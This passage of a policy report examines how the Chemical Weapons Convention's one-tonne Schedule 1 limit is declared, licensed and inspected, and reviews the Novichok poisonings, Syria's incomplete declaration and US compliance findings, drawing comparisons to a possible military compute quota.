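The small-laboratory exception covers production of less than 100 grams and the next exception covers more than 100 grams, so neither covers a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams. American regulations treat that amount as small-laboratory production.

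### What undeclared laboratories do to the total

Only the exception for small laboratories resembles an exclusion for military compute, because sites under it are exempt from declaration and routine inspection, though it does not cover military protective work. These laboratories are still bound by paragraph 2, so whatever they make counts towards the national one-tonne limit, but the state does not have to report it to the OPCW.

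A state could therefore exceed its limit without its declarations showing it. Suppose its declared facilities hold 980 kilograms, and 300 small laboratories each make and keep 90 grams. The laboratories add 27 kilograms, which brings the total to 1,007 and puts the state seven kilograms over the holding limit, although its declarations show it 20 kilograms under.

An error of that size has no military importance. A hundred grams is one ten-thousandth of the national limit, and 160,000 laboratories, each making almost that much annually, would need a year to match Albania's 16 tonnes. The exception also limits only what a laboratory makes in a year, not what it keeps, but a laboratory that kept everything for ten years would still have less than a kilogram.

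This assumes that small laboratories keep their production small. From declarations alone, the OPCW cannot distinguish a laboratory that secretly makes five kilograms from one that lawfully makes 50 grams, because neither is declared. A challenge inspection could expose the difference, but another state would first have to suspect that particular laboratory.

National licensing can fill much of this gap. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 11 British organisations licensed to have Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, including two licensed to make them. Yet since 2010 only one British organisation a year has declared past Schedule 1 activities for the OPCW, almost certainly the operator of the single facility at Porton Down. The two licensed producers therefore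 probably make less than 100 grams each. The British government knows who they are and requires yearly reports from them, but the OPCW has no routine way to identify them.

This arrangement protects against a careless chemist or a criminal, but much less against a government that wants to cheat, because that government would also issue the licences.

### Sending chemicals abroad

Under paragraphs 3 to 6, a state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for the four permitted purposes. The recipient may not transfer them to a third country, although the wording does not prohibit returning them to the sender. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. Within 90 days after the end of the year, each must also declare its transfers in detail, including the quantity, recipient and purpose of each one.

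The final treaty omits the 100-gram annual cap on transfers that the United States proposed in 1983. In principle, a country with no facility of its own could import a full tonne if it could justify needing that much.

Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, has a separate rule. When 5 milligrams or less is transferred for medical or diagnostic purposes, the two governments can notify the OPCW as late as the time of transfer, so hospitals don't have to wait a month for a tiny sample. The exception poses little risk, because collecting a tonne would take 200 million such transfers.

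States make few Schedule 1 transfers. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 of them to the OPCW. Both governments had notified and declared 28 of these, and only the recipient had done so for the other. Double reporting works much less well for the busier trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. In the same year, states declared 807 transfers of those chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. The Schedule 1 rules are stricter, but it also helps that officials can check 29 transfers one at a time.

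### The 2.913 tonnes from old stockpiles

Until 2023, states that had declared chemical weapons could also take agent for laboratory use from those stocks. By the time the last declared stockpile was gone, they had withdrawn a total of 2.913 tonnes for permitted purposes, according to a footnote in the OPCW report.

The OPCW includes these 2.913 tonnes of agent in the 70,493.640 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons whose destruction it has verified. States moved the agent from their arsenals into the system for permitted chemicals instead of destroying it, and it counted towards both limits there. A single state would have needed at least three years to withdraw it all lawfully.

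The withdrawals came to about 0.004 per cent of that category. From 1997 to 2023, the eight states with declared stockpiles withdrew an average of about 112 kilograms a year in total, or 14 kilograms per state. These averages are far below a tonne, and they are some of the best public evidence of the amount of agent that laboratories want. The evidence is only partial, because states also made fresh agent during those years and the average could hide one large withdrawal by a single country.

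With the declared stockpiles gone, existing members can lawfully acquire Schedule 1 chemicals only by making them or receiving them from another member.

### Sharing out a national tonne

The treaty's one-tonne limit applies to each state as a whole, so each government has to make sure that its army, universities, hospitals and companies together do not exceed it.

Canada does this mainly through licences. Under the Government of Canada's *Schedule 1 Chemicals Regulations (Chemical Weapons Convention)* (2004), the total quantity authorised in the country at any time may not exceed one tonne. The limit applies to what people have permission to hold, so officials can check it before anyone makes anything. If 15 facilities each had permission for 10 kilograms, or 150 kilograms in total, at most 850 kilograms would be left for the military research centre at Suffield. The actual amount in the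 country could be lower, since licence holders need not use their full allowance.

A Canadian licence lasts up to three years and allows a facility to produce at most 10 kilograms a year. Applicants must give the amount of each chemical they want for each calendar year, the purpose of each activity, and the name of everyone who will have access. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams also need a licence, though they can apply 60 days in advance rather than 200. Canada therefore has a record of small producers that the treaty does not require it to declare.

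Suffield is Canada's single small-scale facility. It needs no licence, but the regulations apply the treaty's vessel limits to it. It must also report the largest total quantity it stored at any one time in the year, which officials need to check the holding limit. Only one other facility in Canada may be licensed to make agent for protective purposes.

Canada also exempts saxitoxin that occurs naturally in shellfish and ricin in castor beans, as long as nobody extracts them. Without this exemption, a fishmonger could need a licence for mussels contaminated with saxitoxin.

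The United States divides the job between two departments. The Commerce Department regulates civilians under BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, which forbids them to produce Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes. That ban was still in force in August 2026, according to *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Civilians may import the chemicals for protective work, but they must give 45 days' notice of nearly all imports, whatever the quantity.

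For the other three purposes, a company that plans to make more than 100 grams a year must file a declaration 200 days in advance. It then has approval unless BIS objects within 30 days. A laboratory that makes 100 grams or less does not need approval or have to declare its production. American officials therefore get less information about small producers than Canadian officials do.

American companies count only the weight of the Schedule 1 chemical in a mixture, not the solvent or the container. They may ignore the chemical if it is an unavoidable impurity and makes up less than 0.5 per cent of the mixture. Since this threshold is a percentage, the uncounted weight grows with the size of the batch.

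The US Department of Defense (DoD) has separate rules for the military's share. Its instruction on chemical agent security (DoD, 2020) makes an assistant secretary responsible for a system that keeps the department within the treaty's maximum, in coordination with the Commerce Department where necessary. The Army runs both the single small-scale facility and the additional protective facility, and tracks the department's Schedule 1 chemicals at every site. To know the national total, the government must add the Army's inventory to the civilian declarations and allow for whatever the small laboratories have made.

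## Since 1997: how the limit is declared and inspected

Licences help a government stay within the one-tonne limit, but they give other countries no reason to believe its figures. So paragraphs 13 to 20 of Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex list what a state must tell the OPCW about the sites where it makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Paragraphs 21 to 32 cover how inspectors check that information.

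### One facility's calendar

A state that plans to open its first single small-scale facility must send an initial declaration to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff in The Hague, at least 180 days before the facility opens. For a facility opening on 1 July 2027, the deadline would be 2 January. The declaration must give the facility's precise location and a detailed technical description, including an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. States that already had a facility when the treaty took effect for them had 30 days to send theirs.

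The state must also conclude a written facility agreement with the OPCW before it uses the building. The agreement sets out detailed inspection procedures for that site, which lets the two sides settle practical matters in advance, such as which records inspectors will need and how they will protect secrets. The treaty requires each agreement to be based on a model that its members approve together, which makes it harder for a powerful state to bargain for gentler inspections than other states get.

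At the initial inspection, the OPCW's team compares the building with the description and checks that the reaction vessels are within the limits. Years later, another team can still use the diagrams to spot an extra vessel, even if it is not in use during the inspection. To add a vessel lawfully on 1 March 2029, the state must notify the OPCW by 2 September 2028, again 180 days ahead.

Once the facility is running, the state sends two declarations a year. The first is a forecast, due at least 90 days before the year begins, which in practice means 2 October. For each chemical, it gives the quantity that the facility expects to make and the purpose. The second is a report on the past year, due within 90 days of its end. For each Schedule 1 chemical at the facility, the report must include:

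- the production methods and the quantity produced
- the name and quantity of any scheduled ingredients that went into it
- the quantity consumed at the facility, and the purposes
- the quantity received from or shipped to other sites in the country
- the largest quantity in store at any time during the year
- the quantity in store at the end of the year.

A state may lawfully make more than it forecast, but a facility that forecast two kilograms and then reported forty would attract questions.

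The smaller sites that may make up to 10 kilograms a year follow the same timetable. Unlike the single facility, they must also include in their forecasts the periods when they expect to produce, which helps inspectors arrive while work is under way. A research or medical site can leave out its production methods, which may be commercially valuable, but a site doing protective work must include them.

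All of this depends on the state first revealing the facility's location and equipment, which armed forces would want to keep secret for a data centre.

### Different aims at different sites

Inspectors have a narrower task at the single facility than at the smaller ones. Under paragraph 21, they verify that the state has correctly declared the quantities produced there and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. Paragraph 28 sets broader aims for the 10-kilogram sites:

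| | Single small-scale facility | 10-kilogram facilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the declared quantities correct? | Yes, for production | Yes, for production, processing and consumption |
| Is the total within one tonne? | Yes | Not a stated aim |
| Is the site making any undeclared Schedule 1 chemical? | Not a stated aim | Yes |
| Do the quantities fit the needs of the declared purpose? | Not a stated aim | Yes |
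| Has anyone diverted the chemical to another use? | Not a stated aim | Yes |

Inspectors have more to check at a site that makes at most 10 kilograms a year than at the larger single facility. This is probably because the single facility may make any Schedule 1 chemical for any of the four permitted purposes, so negotiators concentrated on its size. The smaller sites were concessions, each for particular work, and inspectors need to confirm that each site is doing only that work.

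Under the treaty, a state may hold only what it can justify, but inspectors at its single facility have no explicit instruction to judge need. A state that accurately declares 900 kilograms there satisfies paragraph 21, even if its laboratories could not plausibly need more than five kilograms. It might still be breaking paragraph 2, but other governments would probably have to raise that as a political matter. The inspectors do have some relevant information, because the state must declare the purposes for which it makes and uses each chemical.

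A team at one site also cannot establish the national total. Suppose a state has 985 kilograms at its single facility, 9 at a second protective site and 8 at each of two medical sites. Every site could pass its own inspection even though together they hold 1,010 kilograms, so someone in The Hague has to add up the declarations.

### Balancing the books

The quantities in the yearly report should balance. The figures below are for one chemical at an imaginary facility that neither imports nor exports it.

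| Entry | Kilograms |
| --- | --- |
| In store at the start of the year | 12.0 |
| Produced | + 5.0 |
| Received from other sites | + 0.5 |
| Consumed | − 4.2 |
| Shipped to other sites | − 0.3 |
| Expected in store at the end of the year | 13.0 |

If the state declares a closing stock of 11 kilograms, it has lost two kilograms or made a mistake. The opening figure must also match the closing figure in the previous year's report, so a state that altered one year's account would have to alter every later one to match.

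The declared maximum provides another check. The largest stock during the year cannot be smaller than the stock at either end of it, and it cannot be larger than everything the facility had at the start plus everything it acquired:

larger of opening and closing stock ≤ maximum stock ≤ opening stock + amount acquired.

Here the maximum must lie between 13.0 and 17.5 kilograms. A figure outside that range is wrong, whatever the explanation.

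These maxima are less helpful for checking the one-tonne limit, because the state reports them separately for each chemical. A facility might hold 600 kilograms of one agent in February and 500 of another in October, after using up most of the first. Its maxima would add up to 1,100 kilograms, even though it may never have held more than a tonne at once. If the maxima for all chemicals at all declared sites add up to less than a tonne, those sites together stayed under the limit, but if they add up to more, inspectors need dated records to tell whether the sites exceeded it. Canada avoids this difficulty at home by requiring Suffield to report its largest combined stock.

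An account can balance and still be false, so inspectors have to compare it with physical evidence. They can weigh what is in the store, but the declared closing stock is the figure for 31 December, and they rarely visit on that date. A team that visits in September has to start from the last declared closing stock, add what the facility has made or received since then, subtract what it has used or shipped, and compare the result with the measured weight. The figures for those months come from the facility's own records because the state has not yet reported on them.

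Production is easier to check than consumption. A given amount of an ingredient can yield only so much product, so a chemist can compare the quantities and ask about a shortfall. When a facility reports that it used up 4.2 kilograms of agent in tests, inspectors can't weigh what is gone. If staff really used 3.2 kilograms and hid the other kilogram elsewhere, the account would still balance and the remaining declared stock would weigh what the records say. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as test results or waste records that did not fit the claimed amount.

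At this scale, a state would need a thousand years to build up a hidden tonne by falsely claiming to have consumed the chemicals. It could do so faster by claiming to consume hundreds of kilograms a year, but it would then have to declare a testing programme far larger than any laboratory seems to need.

Another weakness is that the yearly facility reports cover only sites that produce Schedule 1 chemicals, so sites that only use them are left out. Suppose the single facility ships 300 kilograms a year to an army training centre. The facility's report should name the centre and give the quantity and purpose, but the centre has no duty to report its own stock to the OPCW. After four years, the centre would have received 1,200 kilograms. It might have used nearly all of this in exercises, or it might have stored all of it and put the state over the holding limit. An analyst who added up the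 shipments would see that the state could be over the limit, but couldn't tell whether it was.

### A visit at 24 hours' notice

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for sites that expect inspectors, explains how much notice sites get of routine inspections and how long inspectors can stay. The OPCW must give at least 24 hours' notice before its team reaches the country to inspect a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for most other chemical plants. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit, but inspectors normally have at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 at a Schedule 3 plant.

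A team usually has two to four inspectors, who are full-time OPCW staff. Each inspector needs the host government's acceptance beforehand. British officials meet the team at the airport, check its equipment against an approved list and escort it throughout. The escort normally includes a technical adviser from Dstl at Porton Down. Site staff give a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the buildings if they wish, agree a plan, examine the plant and go through the records. They lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it.

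The UK government wrote the guide mainly for industry, and a facility agreement can set more specific procedures for a site like Porton Down. But the guide shows how much a routine inspection depends on cooperation. Inspectors arrive at an ordinary chemical plant knowing little about it beyond its declaration, and the staff explain the rest. At a Schedule 1 facility, the inspectors at least have the diagrams and the inventory.

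The treaty leaves the frequency of inspections to the OPCW, which under paragraph 23 must base their number, length and intensity on the risk from the chemicals, the characteristics of the facility and the work done there. The members must approve the guidelines for these decisions. Paragraph 22 also requires monitoring with on-site instruments, but does not specify what they should measure. An instrument that kept recording between visits could reveal production that staff had left out of the records.

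### What the OPCW's figures show

At the end of 2024, 24 states had a total of 28 Schedule 1 facilities. At most 24 of these can be single small-scale facilities, and the number could be lower because a state might have only a medical or research site.

The OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 sites in 2024. The table compares them with the other chemical sites the OPCW visits, including plants that make no scheduled chemicals but could be adapted to do so.

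| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 9.8 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8.3 |

Schedule 1 sites make up about half a per cent of the places open to inspection but took a tenth of the inspectors' time (229 of 2,223 days). An average visit took the equivalent of four inspectors working for about five days. At 11 visits a year, the OPCW would inspect each facility about once every two and a half years.

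Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance, in that year's 200 industry inspections. Eleven of the inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend that the state add information to its declarations. The OPCW does not divide these results by type of site, so they could include many Schedule 1 facilities or none. Still, mistakes in declarations are common, and most do not lead inspectors to suspect a violation.

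Only six of the 200 inspections included sampling and analysis, in which the team tests a substance to identify it, so at least five of the 11 Schedule 1 visits went without it. Inspectors can weigh a container to confirm that it holds two kilograms, but without a test they depend on the label and the records to identify its contents.

The number of industry inspections has not fully recovered from the Covid-19 pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. Britain wants the number to return to 241 a year, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

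### Late declarations

Inspectors need up-to-date declarations, and some states send them late. Each October, the OPCW publishes a note showing which states have filed forecasts for their Schedule 1 facilities. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* dates the note on the 2027 forecasts to 16 October 2026.

In 2023, 23 of 24 states met the deadline (OPCW, 2024). The number fell to 21 in 2024, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2024). It was 21 again in 2025, according to that year's report of the same title, which covers forecasts for 2026. The three late states in 2025 were Finland (11 days), Serbia (26 days) and Belgium (34 days). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists their filing dates. All three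 had filed by early November, so the OPCW had every forecast well before 2026 began.

Some states were also late with their reports on past activities. Of the 24 states that reported on Schedule 1 facilities for 2024, Belgium was one day late, Singapore four days and Serbia nearly four months. For 2025, Iran, Serbia and Singapore were missing from the OPCW's list of states that had filed by 31 March 2026. The Executive Council asked states in 2007 to warn the OPCW if they expected difficulties, and Singapore had done so.

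States with Schedule 1 facilities are more likely than others to file their declarations on time. For 2024, 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities to declare (88 per cent) filed on time, compared with 69 of the 90 states (77 per cent) with chemical sites of any type to declare. The overall rate was also 77 per cent the year before, according to the OPCW (2025).

A late report is weak evidence of cheating. Much of the information is classified, and governments have traditionally sent it by diplomatic pouch, which the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) identifies as a cause of delay. The system lets governments send the information online instead, and 66 states had registered users at the end of 2024. A government with something to hide also has good reason to file on time, because a late report would draw attention to it.

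Late reports can still leave inspectors without current figures. Serbia did not report on 2024 until July 2025, so any inspectors who visited earlier that year would not have had its closing stock for 2024.

### Britain's facility at Porton Down

Britain publishes more about its compliance than most of the declaration and inspection rules require. Its single small-scale facility and its site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons are both at Porton Down. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects information from about 350 organisations a year and submits the national declarations to the OPCW online.

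British officials filed the report on 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline, and sent the forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, six weeks early. On 4 April 2025 they also submitted an account of the country's chemical defence programme, which members must provide every year. In 1979 the Soviet delegation would not exchange information of this kind with the Americans. The annual account gives the OPCW some context for a forecast, since a large request for agent would look strange beside a small research programme.

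Britain's licensing system is supposed to keep the national total of Schedule 1 chemicals within one tonne and ensure that people use them only for permitted purposes. Nine of the 11 organisations with licences in 2025 were not allowed to produce the chemicals, and the yearly facility reports do not cover their stocks. The British government can still include those stocks in the national total because licence holders report to it. Britain received one transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals from abroad in 2025 and notified the OPCW on time.

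OPCW inspectors visited the Porton Down facility in 2025, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five British inspections that year ended with no unresolved issues. Britain has received 23 Schedule 1 inspections since 1997. Fifteen took place before 2010, when two organisations were declaring Schedule 1 activities. There were eight from 2010 to 2025, when only one organisation was declaring, an average of one every two years.

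The visits have also become regular, taking place every other year from 2013 to 2025. The 2021 visit went ahead even though the OPCW made only a third of its usual number of industry inspections that year, so Schedule 1 sites may have had priority.

Short notice has less effect when inspections follow a regular pattern. A government that has just been inspected and expects the next visit in two years can be fairly confident of a long period without inspectors, even if it does not know the exact day they will return. It would still need to falsify the records for that period and remove the evidence, and the small reaction vessels would limit how much it could make. The treaty does not stop the OPCW from returning after six months, and an occasional early visit would make the gaps harder to rely on.

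### What the public cannot see

The British report contains dates, licence numbers and inspection counts, but no figure for how much agent the country holds. It shows that officials filed 13 days early, but a reader cannot tell whether Porton Down has one kilogram in store or 500. The OPCW's reports also give the number of facilities and list the states that filed, without the quantities those states declared.

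There are defensible reasons for this secrecy. A list of agents and amounts could expose gaps in a country's protection and show a thief where to look. Some governments want far more secrecy than that. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, and the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its public reports.

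Outsiders cannot check the figures, so they cannot tell whether any country is close to its one-tonne limit, or whether the limit is so high that no country ever comes near it. They have to trust the OPCW's statement that its inspections found no uncertainties.

For a compute quota, this arrangement could offer a compromise between publishing a military's capacity and hiding it completely. A state could declare its number of excluded chips to an international body in confidence, as it now declares its chemical agents, and the body could publish only whether the state had filed and was within its quota. That would keep the figure from the public, but it would not satisfy a defence ministry that distrusted the body. Without access to the chips, the body would also have much less evidence than inspectors have at Porton Down.

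The public lists show which countries say they have Schedule 1 facilities. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States are among the 24 that filed forecasts for 2026. Russia, which once declared the world's largest stockpile, is not on the list. The treaty requires states to declare any protective production, however small, so Russia's absence implies that it planned to make no agent for protective work that year. Routine inspectors cannot check this because they visit only declared sites.

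## Since 1997: undeclared programmes that the limit did not reveal

A state's declaration can be incorrect, because a figure or description in it is wrong, or incomplete, because the state left something out. Inspectors who weigh the stock at a declared facility test whether the declaration is correct, but they learn much less about whether it is complete. The best-known disputes since 1997 have been about completeness.

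### The Novichok poisonings

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War. The Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess died that July after being poisoned in nearby Amesbury by a perfume bottle that contained the same agent.

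Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the agent. An OPCW team collected samples, and the laboratories that tested them confirmed the identification and found the agent very pure. The OPCW did not say who had made it. Chemists can sometimes trace a poison by its impurities, but this one had almost none, and they would also have needed a sample from the suspected laboratory for comparison.

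In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Doctors treated him in Berlin, and a German military laboratory found a Novichok nerve agent in his samples. That October the OPCW confirmed that his blood and urine contained traces of a Novichok.

The British government said in 2018 that Russia had made and stored small quantities of Novichok during the previous decade. The United States certified that Russia had broken the treaty by using "a military-grade nerve agent" in Britain (The Washington Times, 2020). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, the Salisbury attack renewed concern that Russia had not fully declared its production and possession of chemical weapons.

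Russia denies both poisonings. After Salisbury, its officials said that Russia had never had a programme called Novichok and that Britain or another Western country could have made the agent. The Czech president, Miloš Zeman, gave the second claim some support in May 2018 when he said that a Czech military laboratory had made and destroyed a small amount of a related agent in 2017. In Navalny's case, Russian officials said that Russian doctors had found no poison and that Germany was withholding its evidence. The dispute continues, and Russia sent the OPCW another diplomatic note about Salisbury and Amesbury in February 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

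Russia also pointed out that the OPCW had confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. This was true, but the confirmation covered only declared weapons, so the OPCW would have given it even if Russia had left a laboratory off its declaration.

### Why inspecting declared facilities could not settle it

If a Russian laboratory made the agent without declaring it, no number of routine inspections at declared sites would have shown this.

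The list of chemicals also had a gap in 2018, because Novichoks were not yet on Schedule 1. They therefore did not count towards the one-tonne limit, and a laboratory that made them to test masks did not have to report them as Schedule 1 chemicals. Using one to kill was still illegal, because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose.

The amounts were also tiny. The agent in Amesbury came in a perfume bottle. A government could take that much from a lawful, fully declared stock, record it as used in tests, and carry out an assassination without exceeding the one-tonne limit.

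### The 2019 amendment

On 27 November 2019 the treaty's members approved two decisions adding chemicals, including Novichoks, to Schedule 1. One followed a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other followed proposals from Russia. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

From 7 June 2020, the new chemicals counted towards the one-tonne limit, and states had to notify the OPCW of any transfers. The treaty did not specify when a state should declare a laboratory already working with a newly listed chemical. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state that wanted such work to continue in 2021 had to declare the site by 2 October 2020, which gave it 117 days. The site would then receive an initial inspection and need a facility agreement. States' reports on 2020 had to cover work with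 the new chemicals from 7 June.

The two-site limit on protective production also applied, so a defence ministry making Novichok at a third site had to stop or move the work.

The amendment took effect about ten weeks before Navalny's poisoning. The OPCW found that the agent in his samples closely resembled some of the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain told the OPCW that they had found epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog, in samples from his body. The OPCW's Director-General described it as more toxic than VX and replied to the five governments that the treaty covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill people. But epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so a state can make it without counting it towards the one-tonne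 limit.

Members could keep adding chemicals to Schedule 1, but each listing brings licences, limits and inspections that can also burden medical research. Chemists began making epibatidine in the 1990s, for example, in the hope of finding new painkillers. The list will probably always lag behind what a determined laboratory can make.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of them.

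OPCW staff soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and from 2014 a special team questioned Syrian officials about them. Syria amended the declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open, some involving large quantities of agent or weapons. The OPCW judged that the declaration was still not accurate and complete.

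Even thorough access did not resolve the doubts. From 2016 the OPCW had a mandate to inspect two sites of Syria's military research centre twice a year, with access to every room. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. When they raised the finding again in November 2024, during their eleventh round of inspections, the Syrians gave them no new technical information.

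Political pressure did not work either. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the convention's member states suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state.

### What has turned up since the government fell

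Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 other places possibly linked to the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 of them.

| When | What came to light | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 to May 2026 | Two chemical warfare agents in buried, decaying barrels | Site visits and laboratory tests |
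| January 2026 | 14 large containers, empty, and the disappearance of 75 cylinders | Interviews with former weapons experts, then a visit |
| May 2026 | Dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, with chemicals and equipment | Visits to undeclared sites with Syrian help |
| June 2026 | A production site, two storage sites and hidden munitions | A corrected declaration from the new government |

The rockets included the type that Assad's forces used at Ghouta, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June. Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026) reports the June correction, citing Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani.

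The 75 cylinders show how easily evidence can disappear, even under a cooperative government. Former weapons experts told the OPCW about them in August 2025, but the military base near Aleppo that held them was not safe to visit. OPCW staff asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The team found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

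In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons, as Newsday reported. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its verification since 2014. In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

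Nobody knows how much is left. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his country will ever manage a fully accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes an interview in which he partly blamed Israeli air strikes, which hit known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Another problem is that the old government, according to al-Shaibani, hid or destroyed some records.

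Syria's main failure was that its declaration was incomplete. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of what Assad's government had declared, but the government still had bombs elsewhere. OPCW staff suspected this for a decade, so their questioning was useful, but they reached most of the hidden weapons only after the government changed and they had witnesses, documents and escorts. The one-tonne limit did not help them find the weapons. The OPCW has counted the munitions but has not published the weight of agent in them, so it is not possible to say whether the hidden stock was more than a tonne.

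### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Under the treaty, states can request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but none has done so. Diplomats and arms control specialists have offered several reasons.

A request for a challenge inspection publicly accuses another government of breaking the treaty. The accuser has to name a specific site, which may reveal what its spies know. The accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's defence laboratories.

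The accuser also has to consider that if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will present the result as proof of innocence, and any later accusation will be harder to make. Inspectors could easily find nothing even if the accusation were true, because a small stock can be moved in less time than the procedure takes. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, a total of five days. Inspectors can watch the exits and check goods vehicles during part of that time, but the treaty does not let them search people or private cars as they leave. They would have a good chance of finding a factory or a store of bombs, but much less chance of finding a bottle of Novichok.

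Short of a challenge inspection, states can also ask each other for clarification, privately or through the Executive Council, or invite OPCW experts to examine an attack on their own territory, as Britain did after Salisbury. In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little, because the council had authorised inspectors in 2013 to visit any site that a member linked to the weapons programme. The inspectors mainly lacked reliable information about where to go and officials willing to help them.

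The power to request a challenge inspection can deter even if it has never been used, because a government planning a secret plant has to allow for the chance of an inspection. This deterrent effect probably weakens with each year that passes without a request, and a first request also comes to look like a more drastic step.

OPCW staff cannot make up for the members' caution. After allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". He had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work, so any further step was up to the members.

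### American findings about other countries

Without challenge inspections, accusations about undeclared programmes come mainly from national intelligence agencies. The United States publishes the most systematic assessments. The Senate approved the treaty on the condition that the president report every year on other members' compliance. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) covers 2023.

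In its reports from the early 2020s, the department found Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria in breach. It said it could not certify China's compliance because of Chinese military research on toxins and drug-based agents. In 2025 it also found Sudan in breach, after determining that its government had used chemical weapons the year before. Sudan set up a committee to investigate, and the United States (2025) welcomed this in a statement to the OPCW that July. In the same statement, it called Russia's use of chemical munitions in Ukraine, including the choking agent chloropicrin, "clear violations".

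The findings on Burma and Iran mainly concern whether their declarations were complete. American officials say that Burma never declared a weapons programme from the 1980s. In 2018 Kenneth Ward, the US ambassador to the OPCW, accused Iran of hiding a programme and of failing to declare that it had sent chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s. As evidence, he cited chemical-filled shells and bombs of Iranian origin, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). Stricker (2026) reports that Israel and several Western allies have made a similar assessment, in *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memo for a Washington think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran.

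Iran is also one of the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 work for 2026. The American accusation could be true even if inspectors found every figure at Iran's declared facilities correct.

The accusations about Ukraine and Sudan concern the use of chemical weapons, so the limit has little bearing on them. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3. The OPCW's tests of battlefield samples from Ukraine, published at Ukraine's request, confirmed that they contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare, but did not establish who had used it.

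These assessments deserve some caution because much of the evidence is secret and most of the accused governments are American adversaries. In 2003 the United States justified invading Iraq partly by claiming that it had stockpiles of chemical weapons, which turned out not to exist. But Western governments also spent years accusing Assad of keeping chemical weapons, and the finds of 2026 proved them right.

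### What the limit is still good for

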